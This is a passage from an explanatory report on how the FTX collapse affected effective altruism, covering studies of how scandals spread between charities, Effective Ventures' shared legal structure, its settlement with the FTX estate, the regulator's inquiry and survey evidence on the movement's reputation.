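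The scandal may also have had a slower effect. Giving to United Ways stayed flat after inflation over the following years, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Way Fights to Stay Abreast in Changing Fund-Raising Climate* attributes partly to donors' reaction to the scandal, though workplaces were changing too. After a later accounting scandal at the Washington affiliate, donations there fell by $30 million. The national president, who had an interest in playing down the damage, said he saw no effect in other regions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Ways Suffer Worst Fund-Raising Decline in Three Decades*.

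The Catholic Church provides stronger evidence, because accusations of sexual abuse became public in different places at different times. *Losing my religion* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2015) compared zip codes before and after 3,024 such events in the United States between 1980 and 2010. Participation in organised religion fell by 3% in the affected zip codes, equivalent to 9% of local Catholics, and charitable giving fell by 1.3%. Neither had recovered after more than ten years.

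Most of the damage stayed local. Neighbouring zip codes lost a little, and the next ring lost nothing. Within the affected area, however, innocent organisations suffered too. The parish where an accused priest now worked lost about as much as the parish where the abuse had allegedly happened, even if he had arrived decades later. Charities providing social services also lost donations. Because the method compares places with one another, it cannot detect a loss of trust that affected every Catholic parish in the country equally.

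The lost donations probably cost more than the lawsuits. Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimate that the losses could amount to $2.36 billion a year, while the Church's legal settlements and judgments totalled about $3 billion over several decades, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

Their preferred explanation is that people who left their parishes lost contact with a congregation that asked them for money, expected them to give and told them where help was needed. These people did not measurably lose their belief in God or their trust in others. A charity can therefore lose donors who still think well of it, because the community that connected them to it has shrunk.

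### Unrelated charities

Laboratory evidence suggests that a scandal makes people slightly less willing to give to any charity. In *Charity Misconduct on Public Health Issues Impairs Willingness to Offer Help*, Yin, Mao and Ke (2021) asked 440 Chinese adults, mostly students, to read an invented news story about a charity that either misused donations or spent them properly. On a 100-point scale, willingness to give to that charity averaged 6 among those who read about misuse and 72 among the others. For a charity of the reader's own choice, the averages were 70 and 76, a gap about 9% as large.

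Even that may be too high, because nobody in the experiment read a neutral story, so part of the six-point gap could come from good news making people more generous. In a further experiment, 289 participants who had read about misconduct also gave less to a stranger when dividing 100 yuan. This suggests the story affected people's general mood as well as their opinion of charities, and a bad mood may pass before they next donate.

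Surveys taken after the Oxfam scandal give mixed evidence on whether it reduced trust in other charities. Advantage Market Research's press release *New research shows three in ten people now less willing to donate* (2018) reported that three in ten of about 1,000 British residents said they had become less willing to give to non-governmental organisations. But people often say they will give less and then don't. The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* reported that the share of Britons who considered charities trustworthy had fallen below 50% for the first time. Other charities had also been in trouble over the same few years, however, so the Oxfam scandal cannot explain the whole fall. In Australia, a researcher writing for Devpolicy surveyed people about their trust in aid organisations, and named Oxfam as an example in the question put to 500 randomly chosen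 respondents. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people whose question left Oxfam out.

### When other organisations gain

Actual donations to uninvolved charities may even rise after a scandal. In *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, Xu (2022) found that bad news about one charity increased donations to others with similar missions. He used media coverage to identify large shocks to charities' reputations and compared the wording of mission statements to find similar charities. The effect did not appear when he grouped charities by conventional sectors, so research that lumps together every charity in "health" or "international aid" could miss it. The gains in the software study were similarly concentrated among a few very close rivals.

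Some other churches gained members and donations after the Catholic scandal. *Substitution and Stigma* (Hungerman, 2011) compared states with many and few accusations after 2002 and estimated that the Catholic Church lost 2 million members, about 3% of American Catholics. By a rough calculation, other faiths received at least $3 billion in extra donations over about five years. Baptist churches grew, but the Episcopal Church, whose services and structure are much closer to Catholicism, did not. Some Catholics may have wanted a church as different as possible from the one that had angered them, though Hungerman suspects that people often switch to very different churches for more ordinary reasons.

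These gains may not have lasted. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found that some Catholics joined other denominations in the first three years after a local scandal but later ended up with no religious affiliation. Non-Catholic charities may have gained some donations, but far too little to replace what the area had lost.

### What this predicts for effective altruism

The studies suggest that most innocent organisations lose much less than the guilty one. The share of damage passed on was 6% in the software study and 9% in the Chinese experiment. If the scandal caused the whole 4.1% fall in local United Way donations, that fall was 14% as large as the 30% cut at headquarters. These figures measure different things, and only the software study's comes from real decisions with a reasonable comparison. In the model of five causes with a shared name, they would raise each cause's expected yearly damage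 by roughly 25 to 55%, instead of the 80% in the earlier example.

These averages hide large differences between organisations. Swedish customers reacted to a type of owner, and foreign buyers reacted to a country label. The heaviest losses in effective altruism should therefore fall on organisations that outsiders immediately connect with the movement. An organisation with "effective altruism" in its name is more exposed than a bednet charity whose donors have never heard the phrase. The United Way case also suggests that members will play down the connection, leaving the central institutions with less support.

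The comparison with charity scandals fails in an important way, because a donor rather than a charity committed the FTX fraud. When a charity steals, donors learn that charities sometimes steal. Bankman-Fried took money from customers of an exchange, which is not evidence about whether a malaria charity buys the bednets it promises. For that reason, the reputational damage to other organisations should be weaker than in the charity cases.

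But Bankman-Fried had said he was getting rich to give money away, and prominent effective altruists had vouched for him, so people could reasonably doubt the movement's ideas and its leaders' judgement. The damage can also depend heavily on what leaders knew. Hungerman notes that earlier abuse cases did relatively little harm to the Catholic Church's reputation. The outcry came in 2002, after the *Boston Globe* reported that Church leaders had known about a priest's history and kept giving him posts with access to children. The wrongs are very different, but the Catholic case suggests that reports of the 2018 warnings about Bankman-Fried could hurt the movement more than the fraud alone.

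Gains to rivals should also be smaller. When a charity is disgraced, its donors may still want to support the same kind of work, but the money FTX had been giving away disappeared with it. An AI safety group outside effective altruism could gain only if other funders or recruits left the movement and still cared about AI. The loss of FTX's money also means that a fall in a charity's income after November 2022 may reflect a lost grant rather than lost trust.

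Large grantmakers can investigate an organisation before deciding whether a scandal elsewhere matters, as hedge funds did with software firms, but students choosing a group to join usually can't. *Losing the faith* found that behaviour typical of occasional Catholics was less common at Philadelphia churches connected to an accused priest. Volunteers who already belong to an organisation may be harder to put off. A study summarised by ERNOP (2026) found that the more serious volunteers considered a wrong, the more it affected their willingness to donate, with no significant effect on their willingness to volunteer. Researchers have studied volunteers much less than donors, so there is least evidence about the people field-building tries to recruit.

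## How did one charity pass the damage on to a dozen projects?

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the two Effective Ventures charities hosted eleven projects and three independent researchers. Two of the projects, BlueDot Impact and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), worked on AI. GovAI studied how governments and companies should manage the technology. The charities also hosted CEA, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and *Asterisk*. EA Funds made grants to small projects, Longview Philanthropy advised wealthy donors, Non-Trivial ran an online fellowship for teenagers, and the Forethought Foundation promoted research into global priorities. The eleventh project was Wytham Abbey, a conference venue in a manor house near Oxford.

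The projects had their own names and leaders, but legally they were parts of the same two charities. If GovAI hired a researcher in Oxford, the UK charity was the employer. If Longview accepted a grant in the US, the US charity would face any demand to return it.

Giving What We Can traces the arrangement to 2011, when it joined forces with the newly founded 80,000 Hours. The two registered as a single company in February 2012.

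### Controls that did not keep up with the money

The UK charity's income rose from £18.64 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.57 million the year after, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*. Its management changed much less. Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer trustees made decisions that full-time executives would normally make. The UK projects had one in-house lawyer, who started in July 2022, and the US charity had none. The Charity Commission found that the UK charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022 and had not followed its own financial policies as its income grew. In September 2022 EV Ops, the operations team that served all the projects, said it was close to capacity but still invited new projects to apply.

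Each project also had less oversight than a separate charity of its size might have had. EV's trustees worked more hours than charity trustees usually do, but they split those hours among a dozen projects. Neither board had a policy for what to do if one project endangered the others, for example by attracting bad press or running out of money. The boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX collapsed but had done little about them.

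Some projects got into trouble in 2022 because they spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect they were spending EV's unrestricted funds, which could have gone to other projects. The promises may have been large. TIME had counted $31.8 million in Future Fund grants to CEA and Longview alone, but all of EV's projects received only $26.8 million from FTX in 2022. If TIME's count is right and those grants were to come through EV, at least $5 million never arrived.

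### The FTX estate's claim

The FTX estate's claim was against the charities, but FTX had given the money for particular projects. Most of the US charity's share had been for CEA and Longview, according to a discussion of the court papers started by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, accounted for $2.5 million, and Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund (part of EA Funds) for about $750,000 each.

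Robinson announced settlement payments of $26,786,503, which equals everything the charities received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The US charity paid $22.54 million of this. The Charity Commission reported only the remaining $4,246,503, which the UK charity returned, because it oversees charities in England and Wales.

The estate did not recover about $2.7 million that FTX's companies had sent the US charity in 2018 and 2019. A commenter in Habryka's discussion thought the charity had much better defences for the 2018 money, partly because the companies had paid it more than four years before they went bankrupt. The same commenter thought EV probably had no viable defence for the 2022 money.

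Donors to uninvolved projects did not pay for the settlement. Robinson explained that all of the money had either come from FTX or came from a donor who agreed to this use of it. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy. The claim could have taken money from every project, and it took little from most of them only because a wealthy donor was willing to help. In June 2024 the UK charity's own free reserves, meaning money not tied up in particular projects or in property, were £1.3 million below zero.

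In January 2023 Effective Ventures (2023) assured the public that its UK charity did not rely on FTX-related funds for its future operations. Robinson later said that EV was in a financial crisis at the time, because it had counted on receiving millions from FTX in the coming years and also faced claims for money it had already received. These accounts can both be true, because the assurance did not cover EV's US charity, which had received 84% of the money that EV repaid. But a donor to a project that both charities hosted might have been too reassured by the January statement.

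### The regulator's inquiry

EV's UK trustees reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission as a serious incident on 19 November 2022, eight days after the filing. The Commission asked for more information, and on 2 December the trustees replied that they had excluded colleagues with actual or perceived conflicts of interest from all decisions about FTX.

Sources differ on when the inquiry began. Effective Ventures dated the launch to 2023 in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry*, but the regulator's report and its press release (2024) both give 19 December 2022, as does Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023). The dates probably differ because the regulator did not announce the inquiry until 30 January 2023.

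An inquiry of this kind lets the regulator demand documents and answers, appoint an interim manager to run the charity, and replace trustees, as Effective Ventures told its supporters on the day of the announcement. The inquiry is not an accusation, but these powers apply to the whole charity, so an interim manager appointed because of FTX would also have controlled the UK money and staff of GovAI and 80,000 Hours.

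One reader who commented on that announcement had skimmed ten old inquiry reports. Four of the charities had closed, and the regulator had intervened in four more, for example by appointing new trustees or disqualifying old ones. Project leaders had reason to be nervous, even though other readers pointed out that many of those cases had begun with obvious wrongdoing and that only about half of all inquiries seem to lead to a published report.

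After a 17-month inquiry, the Charity Commission concluded that EV's trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets. They had kept the FTX money separate and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency to handle it. This clearance protects people from prosecution for dealing with property they suspect comes from crime. The Commission found no evidence that the trustees had mismanaged a conflict of interest over FTX's donations.

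The regulator also found that the charity had no training on conflicts of interest and, until October 2022, did not require new trustees to disclose them. It thought these gaps had caused no harm, partly through luck, but had exposed the charity to risk. Both trustees with FTX connections resigned during the inquiry.

The inquiry also covered a matter unrelated to FTX. In February 2023 the trustees filed a second serious incident report, about an old safeguarding incident involving a man who later became a trustee. They investigated and found no wider pattern, and the regulator advised them to strengthen their safeguarding policies further. Projects that shared the legal entity were therefore exposed to any other problem an investigator might find.

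Effective Ventures (2024) summarised the result as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That is fair to say of the trustees' conduct, but it leaves out a lot. A commenter on EV's announcement gave a better summary, writing that the charity had operated below the regulator's expected standard in several areas and had since fixed the problems.

### The Mintz investigation

EV commissioned its own investigation soon after the collapse. Before negotiating with the FTX estate, its leaders needed to know whether anyone in the organisation had taken part in the fraud. They also knew that the regulator looks more favourably on charities that investigate themselves. Lawyers from Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023.

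The firm found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the fraud, and this finding is credible. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent 11 years as a prosecutor in the office that later convicted Bankman-Fried. In a comment on Robinson's announcement, he pointed out that trial evidence supported the finding. Three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors, testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew about the fraud.

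But the finding is narrow, because people can be innocent of fraud and still have ignored warnings about a donor's honesty. EV published nothing from the investigation on whether anyone had ignored such warnings. It said that publishing more could expose confidential information and give up legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers out of court. Legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000, not counting staff time.

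Many people in the movement wanted a fuller, public investigation. Robinson argued against one because he thought an outsider could learn something new only by promising confidentiality to the people who knew most, and then couldn't publish enough to convince anyone. He also thought many of those people had legal or reputational reasons not to cooperate. His prediction is reasonable, but he was chief executive of an organisation that such an investigation would have examined. Staff at projects with no connection to FTX had no access to the evidence, so they could not settle the matter themselves.

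### Rules for everyone

Within weeks, EV's board ordered Giving What We Can to stop the drive for new pledges it was running. Luke Freeman, its executive director, explained that the board had set a cautious general rule and had no time to consider exceptions. The board had some reason for caution, since Giving What We Can had itself received FTX money, and asking the public for donations during the scandal could have looked insensitive. But a separate board overseeing only that project could have judged the drive on its merits.

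Nobody has published an estimate of how many pledges were lost because of the pause. *Building sustainable momentum* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2026) cites Giving What We Can's estimate that each pledge of 10% of income leads to about $15,000 in additional donations over time. At that rate, losing 100 pledges would cost charities about $1.5 million. Some people who did not pledge that winter probably did so later, so the actual loss would be lower.

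The communications policy affected every project and lasted much longer. In November and December 2022, anyone at EV needed central approval to speak publicly about FTX. EV loosened the rule a little in late December, and from February 2023 staff needed approval only to discuss EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX. By October 2024 the remaining restrictions covered the settlement's details and legal implications, and the structure of the charities.

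EV adopted the policy because its lawyers repeatedly warned that public statements carried serious legal risk. A careless remark by someone at one project could have helped the FTX estate in a claim against the whole charity. CEA had much more to gain from speaking openly than GovAI or Longview did, because its job was to look after the community, but an ill-judged statement by CEA would have put their money at risk too. Robinson said that this shared risk was a large part of why EV chose to be so cautious.

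The two-country structure made the problem worse. British law protects fewer communications between lawyers and clients than American law does, which makes documents easier to obtain in Britain, while lawsuits are more likely in the US. EV's leaders feared being exposed to both. They also struggled to explain the risks to staff without losing legal privilege. Some staff were so confused or frightened that they stayed silent even after the rules changed.

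MacAskill, still a trustee of the UK charity at the time, tried several times to publish his thoughts on FTX, but EV's lawyers strongly advised the charity not to allow it. To people who didn't know about the policy, his silence could easily have looked like indifference or guilt. Robinson later concluded that the policy had seriously damaged the community's ability to understand what had happened and had contributed to a loss of trust in leaders and institutions. He remained unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake, because it may have prevented lawsuits, but he was more confident that it had been too strict. When EV's executives questioned their outside lawyers closely, they often found that the advice had been too broad.

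EV also restricted whose money projects could take. It began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000, and kept a central list of people whose donations it would refuse. At least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. The checks relied mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and Robinson doubted that they would have uncovered the fraud at FTX.

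The crisis may have done the most harm by taking up attention. For many months after EV hired chief executives, its boards still met for an hour twice a week, and every trustee who had been there when FTX collapsed eventually left. Robinson found that FTX itself took up surprisingly little of his time, and that most of it went on repairs such as finding new trustees, hiring lawyers and rewriting policies. Lawyers hired in a hurry were expensive, and he thought EV could have done much of this work more cheaply before the crisis.

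### Does sharing an entity make people too cautious?

In 2023 a writer who had once run a sponsored project, and had received FTX money herself, argued on the EA Forum that shared legal entities make people cautious and quiet. Because projects in one entity share legal risks almost equally, she argued, the easiest response is for every project to take fewer risks, including some that it would have been right to take. Even when nobody objects to a risk, somebody has to ask all the other projects, which takes so much time and negotiation that people often give up before they get an answer.

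This can happen even if everyone is sensible. Suppose one of the five hypothetical projects, each with $2 million, wants to publish a frank statement that it values at $50,000. The statement has a 2% chance of leading to a successful $5 million claim. On its own, the project risks only its $2 million, so the expected cost is $40,000 and it publishes. In a shared entity, the full $5 million is at risk, so the expected cost rises to $100,000 and the entity should tell the project to keep quiet.

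In this example, separation also shifts some of the risk to the claimant instead of removing it. In the 2% of cases where the claim succeeds, the separate project pays $2 million and the claimant does not receive the other $3 million. Few people will mind if the claim is unjust, but if the statement did hurt someone, the shared entity was right to be more careful, because it would have had to pay for all of the harm.

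The writer's main evidence was less clear than she had first thought. Someone at EV had refused to let a project leader comment publicly on a controversial subject. When she checked the story, her source told her that the leader had written the comments in anger, and that EV might have agreed if the leader had persisted. The source could not let her publish the full story without consulting colleagues, which would have started another round of negotiation. The need to consult them illustrated her point well, but without the full story readers could not judge whether the comments would have done any good.

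She also argued that sponsorship makes fraud easier to miss, because people who deal with sponsored projects get used to cheques and invoices with the wrong name on them. Her first payment from the FTX Future Fund came through CEA, and her second came from a company called North Dimension. She didn't find this suspicious at the time, but it turned out that FTX and Alameda had improperly shared that company's bank account.

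Defenders of sponsorship replied that she had generalised from a badly run sponsor. The head of one small research group had set it up as an independent organisation, then chose to have Rethink Priorities, a larger research organisation, host it. The group no longer needed to hire its own operations staff, and if the person who handled its affairs left, the sponsor would find a replacement. The sponsor also watched its finances closely and would object to anything improper. On this view, a good sponsor reduces the chance of a scandal as well as spreading the damage from one. The group's head also pointed out that divisions of large companies share a brand and accept its restrictions because they gain more than they lose.

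The writer answered that company departments rarely want to risk their own organisation for the public good, though charities sometimes should. She also noted that EV had seemed to approve everything until the crisis, when it was too late for projects to leave. Small projects can therefore find it hard to judge a sponsor before a crisis.

Some project leaders told Robinson during the crisis that joining EV had been a good choice, and outside organisations kept asking to join. One reader, commenting on Robinson's announcement of the settlement, suggested keeping sponsorship but moving it to an organisation that does little else. Its trustees would be people with the time and skill to supervise projects, rather than some of the most prominent people in the movement.

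Robinson's account of the communications policy seems to strengthen the case against large shared entities, because he had run one and still agreed that projects had silenced one another. But most of EV's problems came from combining large projects that had very different attitudes to risk. A three-person group that would otherwise spend months on paperwork has less to lose from a sponsor's caution. Even the critic thought sponsorship would still make sense for short projects and new ones.

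### The decision to split up

The UK trustees decided in November 2023 to make every hosted project independent, and Robinson announced the plan together with the settlement in December. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Robinson also wanted to separate their legal, reputational and financial risks, so that a lawsuit or scandal at one would no longer endanger the rest. He added that a charity holding a lot of money attracts more lawsuits, that projects would benefit from their own boards, and that EV could not set one communications or risk policy that suited everybody.

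Rob Gledhill, chief executive of the UK charity, responded to readers who suspected that the regulator had forced the decision. He denied that the regulator had encouraged it or that EV was acting in anticipation of anything the regulator might do. A commenter doubted another suggestion, that projects wanted to escape the effective altruism name, because the largest projects to leave (CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can) all openly identified with the movement.

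EV was also compared to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which keeps its businesses as legally distinct companies to limit how far one can be held liable for another's debts. EV could in principle have become a similar parent organisation. A commenter objected that courts respect such divisions only if the companies are truly separate, and that separating EV's projects enough would remove much of the benefit of centralising them.

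Independence reduces legal risk the most. If someone sues GovAI now, the claim should not reach Giving What We Can's donations. Independence reduces financial risk less, because the projects can still depend on the same donor. Open Philanthropy provided £7.1 million of the UK charity's £12.1 million income in the year to June 2025, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). For projects that keep the movement's name, reputational risk changes least, although each project can now decide for itself when to speak and whose money to accept.

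### Which projects have left?

Robinson expected the process to take one or two years, but it took longer. Giving What We Can completed its separation on 31 August 2024, and Longview had left by October 2024. Effective Ventures lists departure dates for GovAI, Forethought, 80,000 Hours and Non-Trivial. In early 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism confirmed that it was the last project still inside Effective Ventures, so BlueDot Impact and *Asterisk* had also left by then.

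| Project | Position |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Independent since 31 August 2024 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Independent by October 2024 |
| GovAI | Independent since 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Independent since 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Independent since 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | Independent since 11 April 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact, *Asterisk* | Independent by early 2026 |
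| EA Funds | Merged into CEA on 1 July 2025 |
| CEA | Still inside EV in early 2026, aiming to leave by mid-2026 |
| Wytham Abbey | Closed, and the house sold in November 2025 |

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had already missed one deadline for leaving Effective Ventures (EV). *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) gave 1 July 2025 as the date for the two projects to merge and leave together. They merged on that date but stayed inside EV. It is unclear whether CEA met its later target. When a reader asked why CEA should leave if it was the last project in EV, CEA replied that EV's structure requires two chief executives, one in each country, while CEA's own structure would need only one.

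EV itself has been slow to close. In Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2024), the trustees expected to wind up the UK charity "in 2025 or beyond", and a year later they changed this to 2026 or beyond. As part of the process, EV sold Wytham Abbey, which it had bought in April 2022 with £17 million from Open Philanthropy, not FTX. EV put the house up for sale after its main funders withdrew their support, and it sold for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). In the year to June 2025, EV spent about £280,000 of its central funds on running the house, and GovAI contributed another £5,250.

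The organisations still share people after separating legally. The boards that 80,000 Hours appointed when it became independent include staff from CEA, Longview and Open Philanthropy, as well as EV's general counsel. One of the UK charity's three trustees works at Open Philanthropy and has significant influence over some of its grants to EV's projects. EV discloses this connection in its accounts and opens each board meeting by asking for declarations of conflicts of interest.

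The merger of CEA and EA Funds also goes against the reasoning behind the split. A commenter on Robinson's 2023 announcement had said that EA Funds could tolerate little legal risk because it passes on large amounts of other people's money, while CEA creates such risk because it handles complaints about misconduct in the community. A successful claim over CEA's community work could still threaten an organisation that funds work on global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future.

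## How much did the scandal damage effective altruism's reputation?

The FTX scandal clearly reduced effective altruists' trust in their leaders and institutions. It is less clear how much the scandal harmed the movement's reputation among outsiders, most of whom had never heard of effective altruism. A research organisation within the movement carried out most of the surveys on both questions. Records of donations, pledges and readership also provide evidence, but they rarely show why people acted as they did.

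### Members

A regular survey of effective altruists was already under way when FTX collapsed, and in December 2022 the researchers added questions about the crisis. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports the answers of 1,312 people. They rated their current satisfaction with the community out of 10, and also how satisfied they remembered being at the start of November, before the collapse. The mean was 0.54 points lower after the collapse, and the median fell from 8 to 7.

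People disagreed about whether this was a large fall. Ben West, then interim managing director of CEA, introduced *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) by saying that the crash had not changed attitudes much overall. One reader replied that surveys like this usually give averages between 7 and 9.5, because very dissatisfied people leave and stop answering, so half a point to a point is a large part of the range. Another comment reported that, of 951 people who had given both ratings, 43% had lowered their rating, 53% had kept it the same and 4% had raised it. Two-thirds of those who lowered it did so by a single point, so many members became slightly less happy but few turned against the community.

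Members worried more about effective altruism's organisations and leaders than about its principles. In the December survey, 58% said the crisis had made them concerned about central organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, 48% about those organisations' leaders, and 25% about the movement's principles. About 31% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public.

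After the FTX collapse, members who gave high priority to global poverty and mental health were more worried, and more inclined to distance themselves from the movement, than members who gave high priority to AI and other long-term risks. The FTX Future Fund had paid for long-term work, so the people most put off tended to favour the causes that had gained least from its money. This link with funding may be a coincidence, since members with long-term priorities had already been more satisfied with the community in earlier surveys. Satisfaction fell by similar amounts in all the groups that Rethink Priorities compared.

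Faulty memory may have distorted the 0.54-point fall in satisfaction. A later survey asked members how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. Those whose earlier answers the researchers could find remembered an average of 6.9 but had given an average of 7.4 at the time, an error about as large as the fall itself. Ratings that people gave on different days of the 2022 survey are better evidence because they did not rely on memory. These ratings went down after FTX failed, among both highly engaged and less engaged members.

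The later survey ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 and had 398 respondents. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 just after the collapse. Asked about FTX, 46% said they wanted the community to change more than it already had, and 26% disagreed. The survey also found that 41% agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership", while 22% disagreed, though one of the researchers gave this result little weight because he thought the question was somewhat leading.

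By then FTX was one complaint among many. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, while 22% named the way the movement chose between causes. The December 2022 survey came too early to capture some of the anger at leaders, because TIME did not report the 2018 warnings about Bankman-Fried until 2023. Controversies over reports of sexual misconduct and the purchase of Wytham Abbey also peaked during or after that survey, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of FTX.

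Members also changed how they talked about the movement. In the later survey, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its ideas or projects, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA altogether. Only 6% had permanently stopped promoting it, and fewer than 3% had stopped donating. Many people therefore still supported the work but thought the name now hurt it.

Satisfaction seems to have steadied since. The average was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in the full 2022 survey and 7.11 in 2024, and the researchers did not consider the decline statistically significant. In *EA Survey 2022*, 84.1% of members expected to still be involved in three years, compared with 85.9% in 2024. However, people who leave rarely fill in surveys for members, so these figures could stay steady even if the scandal drove many people away.

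### The public and students

Most outsiders had no opinion of effective altruism for FTX to change. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 22% said they were familiar with it, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) explains why this figure is far too high. People often claim to know a term because they recognise the words in it. In one survey, more than 12% of respondents claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore ask people who claim to know effective altruism to explain it, and count only those whose answers show that they understand it.

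| Survey of US adults | Sample | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Clearly knew what it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the collapse | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | about 1,300 | 16% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | about 1% |

The decline in the last column probably comes at least partly from stricter checks that the researchers later used to catch people who had looked up the answer. There is no sign that FTX made the movement famous. Bankman-Fried was much better known. In 2025, according to Rethink Priorities, about 20% of American adults said they had heard of him and 16% had heard of FTX, both slightly lower than the year before. Before the collapse, Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* estimated that 2.1% had heard of MacAskill.

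Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers asked university students what they thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had heard of it. West reported that 13 (5.6%) of the 233 who had heard of it mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, CEA asked some organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers brought up FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, although one thought that might change in the autumn.

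People who connected effective altruism with FTX thought much less of it. In the 2025 survey, people who clearly knew what effective altruism was gave it an average rating of 4.4 if they had also heard of FTX and 5.6 if they had not. The scandal may explain some of this gap, but people who had heard of FTX may also follow the news more closely and have read other criticism of the movement. In the 2024 survey, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining what effective altruism was. All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of those who did.

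### What the surveys could miss

The small numbers make these surveys weak evidence that little changed. If 1% of 5,600 people clearly know what effective altruism is, the researchers have about 56 opinions to study, and an approval rating of 65% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. *Pulse 2024* reported that 51% of the people who clearly knew the movement viewed it positively and 38% negatively. In the next survey, in early 2025, the positive share was at least 65%, but the researchers could not say that attitudes had improved. They would have had just as much trouble detecting a fall of that size.

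Interviewers asked students where they had heard of effective altruism and what it meant. A student who had joined a group in 2021 and later lost respect for the movement because of FTX could have answered both questions without mentioning the scandal. The 5.6% figure is therefore better read as the share of students who thought of FTX first, and the share whose opinion had fallen could be considerably higher. A commenter on West's post suggested asking people directly whether they had any concerns about effective altruism.

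A movement that tries to influence governments, companies and rich donors also depends on a small number of people whom national surveys rarely reach. If 20,000 Americans work on technology policy, a random sample of 5,600 adults would include fewer than one of them on average. These people are far more likely than the public to know about both FTX and effective altruism, and they can refuse a meeting or a grant without saying why. Another commenter asked West whether anyone planned to survey machine-learning researchers, academics or people in the San Francisco technology industry. West knew of no such plans but thought such surveys would be useful.

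West had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. He found this plausible, but suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much their colleagues care about the movement's troubles. Other members thought the damage among influential people was real. One reported that friendly organisations had explicitly said they did not want to be publicly associated with the movement. Such reports carry some weight because they come from people who deal with those organisations, but they are too few to show how common such refusals are.

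The evidence on major donors is also anecdotal. Fundraisers for projects connected to Effective Ventures told West that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, a few were giving more to make up for the loss of FTX, and most had hardly changed. His best guess was that fundraising had barely suffered for particular causes and had suffered mildly to moderately for the movement itself, not counting the loss of FTX's own money. If he was right, donors distinguished between the movement and its causes. However, his informants had some reason to sound confident, because they were still asking these donors for money.

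### Donations, pledges and readers

*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, an analysis posted on the EA Forum in October 2023, makes the strongest case that the surveys understate the harm. It collected public data on people's behavior since the collapse and found that most measures had worsened.

From its start in 2017 until December 2022, EA Funds had more donors every month than in the same month a year earlier. By September 2023 it had about 20% fewer donors than a year earlier, and the fewest in any month since November 2020. Donations through August 2023 were 35% lower than in the same months of 2022, but some unusually large gifts then reduced the drop to 23% for the first nine months.

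December is normally the best month for charities. In the previous five years, EA Funds had on average 36% more donors in December than in November, but in 2022 it had only 6% more. If the usual pattern had held, it would have had about 28% more donors that December than it did. Some donors may have stayed away for legal reasons, fearing that the FTX estate would end up with their money because EA Funds was part of Effective Ventures.

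New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by about 70%. Between April and September 2023, 131 people joined, or about 22 a month, roughly 50 fewer per month than the year before. At Giving What We Can's estimate of $15,000 in extra donations per pledge, a year of that shortfall would cost charities about $9 million. This is an upper estimate of the scandal's effect, because 2022 had been an exceptional year and Effective Ventures had ordered the charity to pause its pledge drive after the collapse.

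Fewer people were finding out about the movement too. Its newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month for two and a half years, then lost an average of 153 a month from December 2022 to the start of September 2023. CEA later corrected an error in the data and said subscriber numbers had been flat in the last part of that period. Visits to the website's introduction to effective altruism fell to their lowest level since records began in 2017. The EA Forum had 143% more active users in October 2022 than a year earlier, but by August 2023 year-on-year growth had fallen to zero.

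Google search volume for effective altruism returned to normal within months, but related searches became more negative. In early 2022, one of the 19 most common related searches was clearly negative. In summer 2023, eight of the 19 were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those eight were directly about FTX.

### Did FTX cause the decline?

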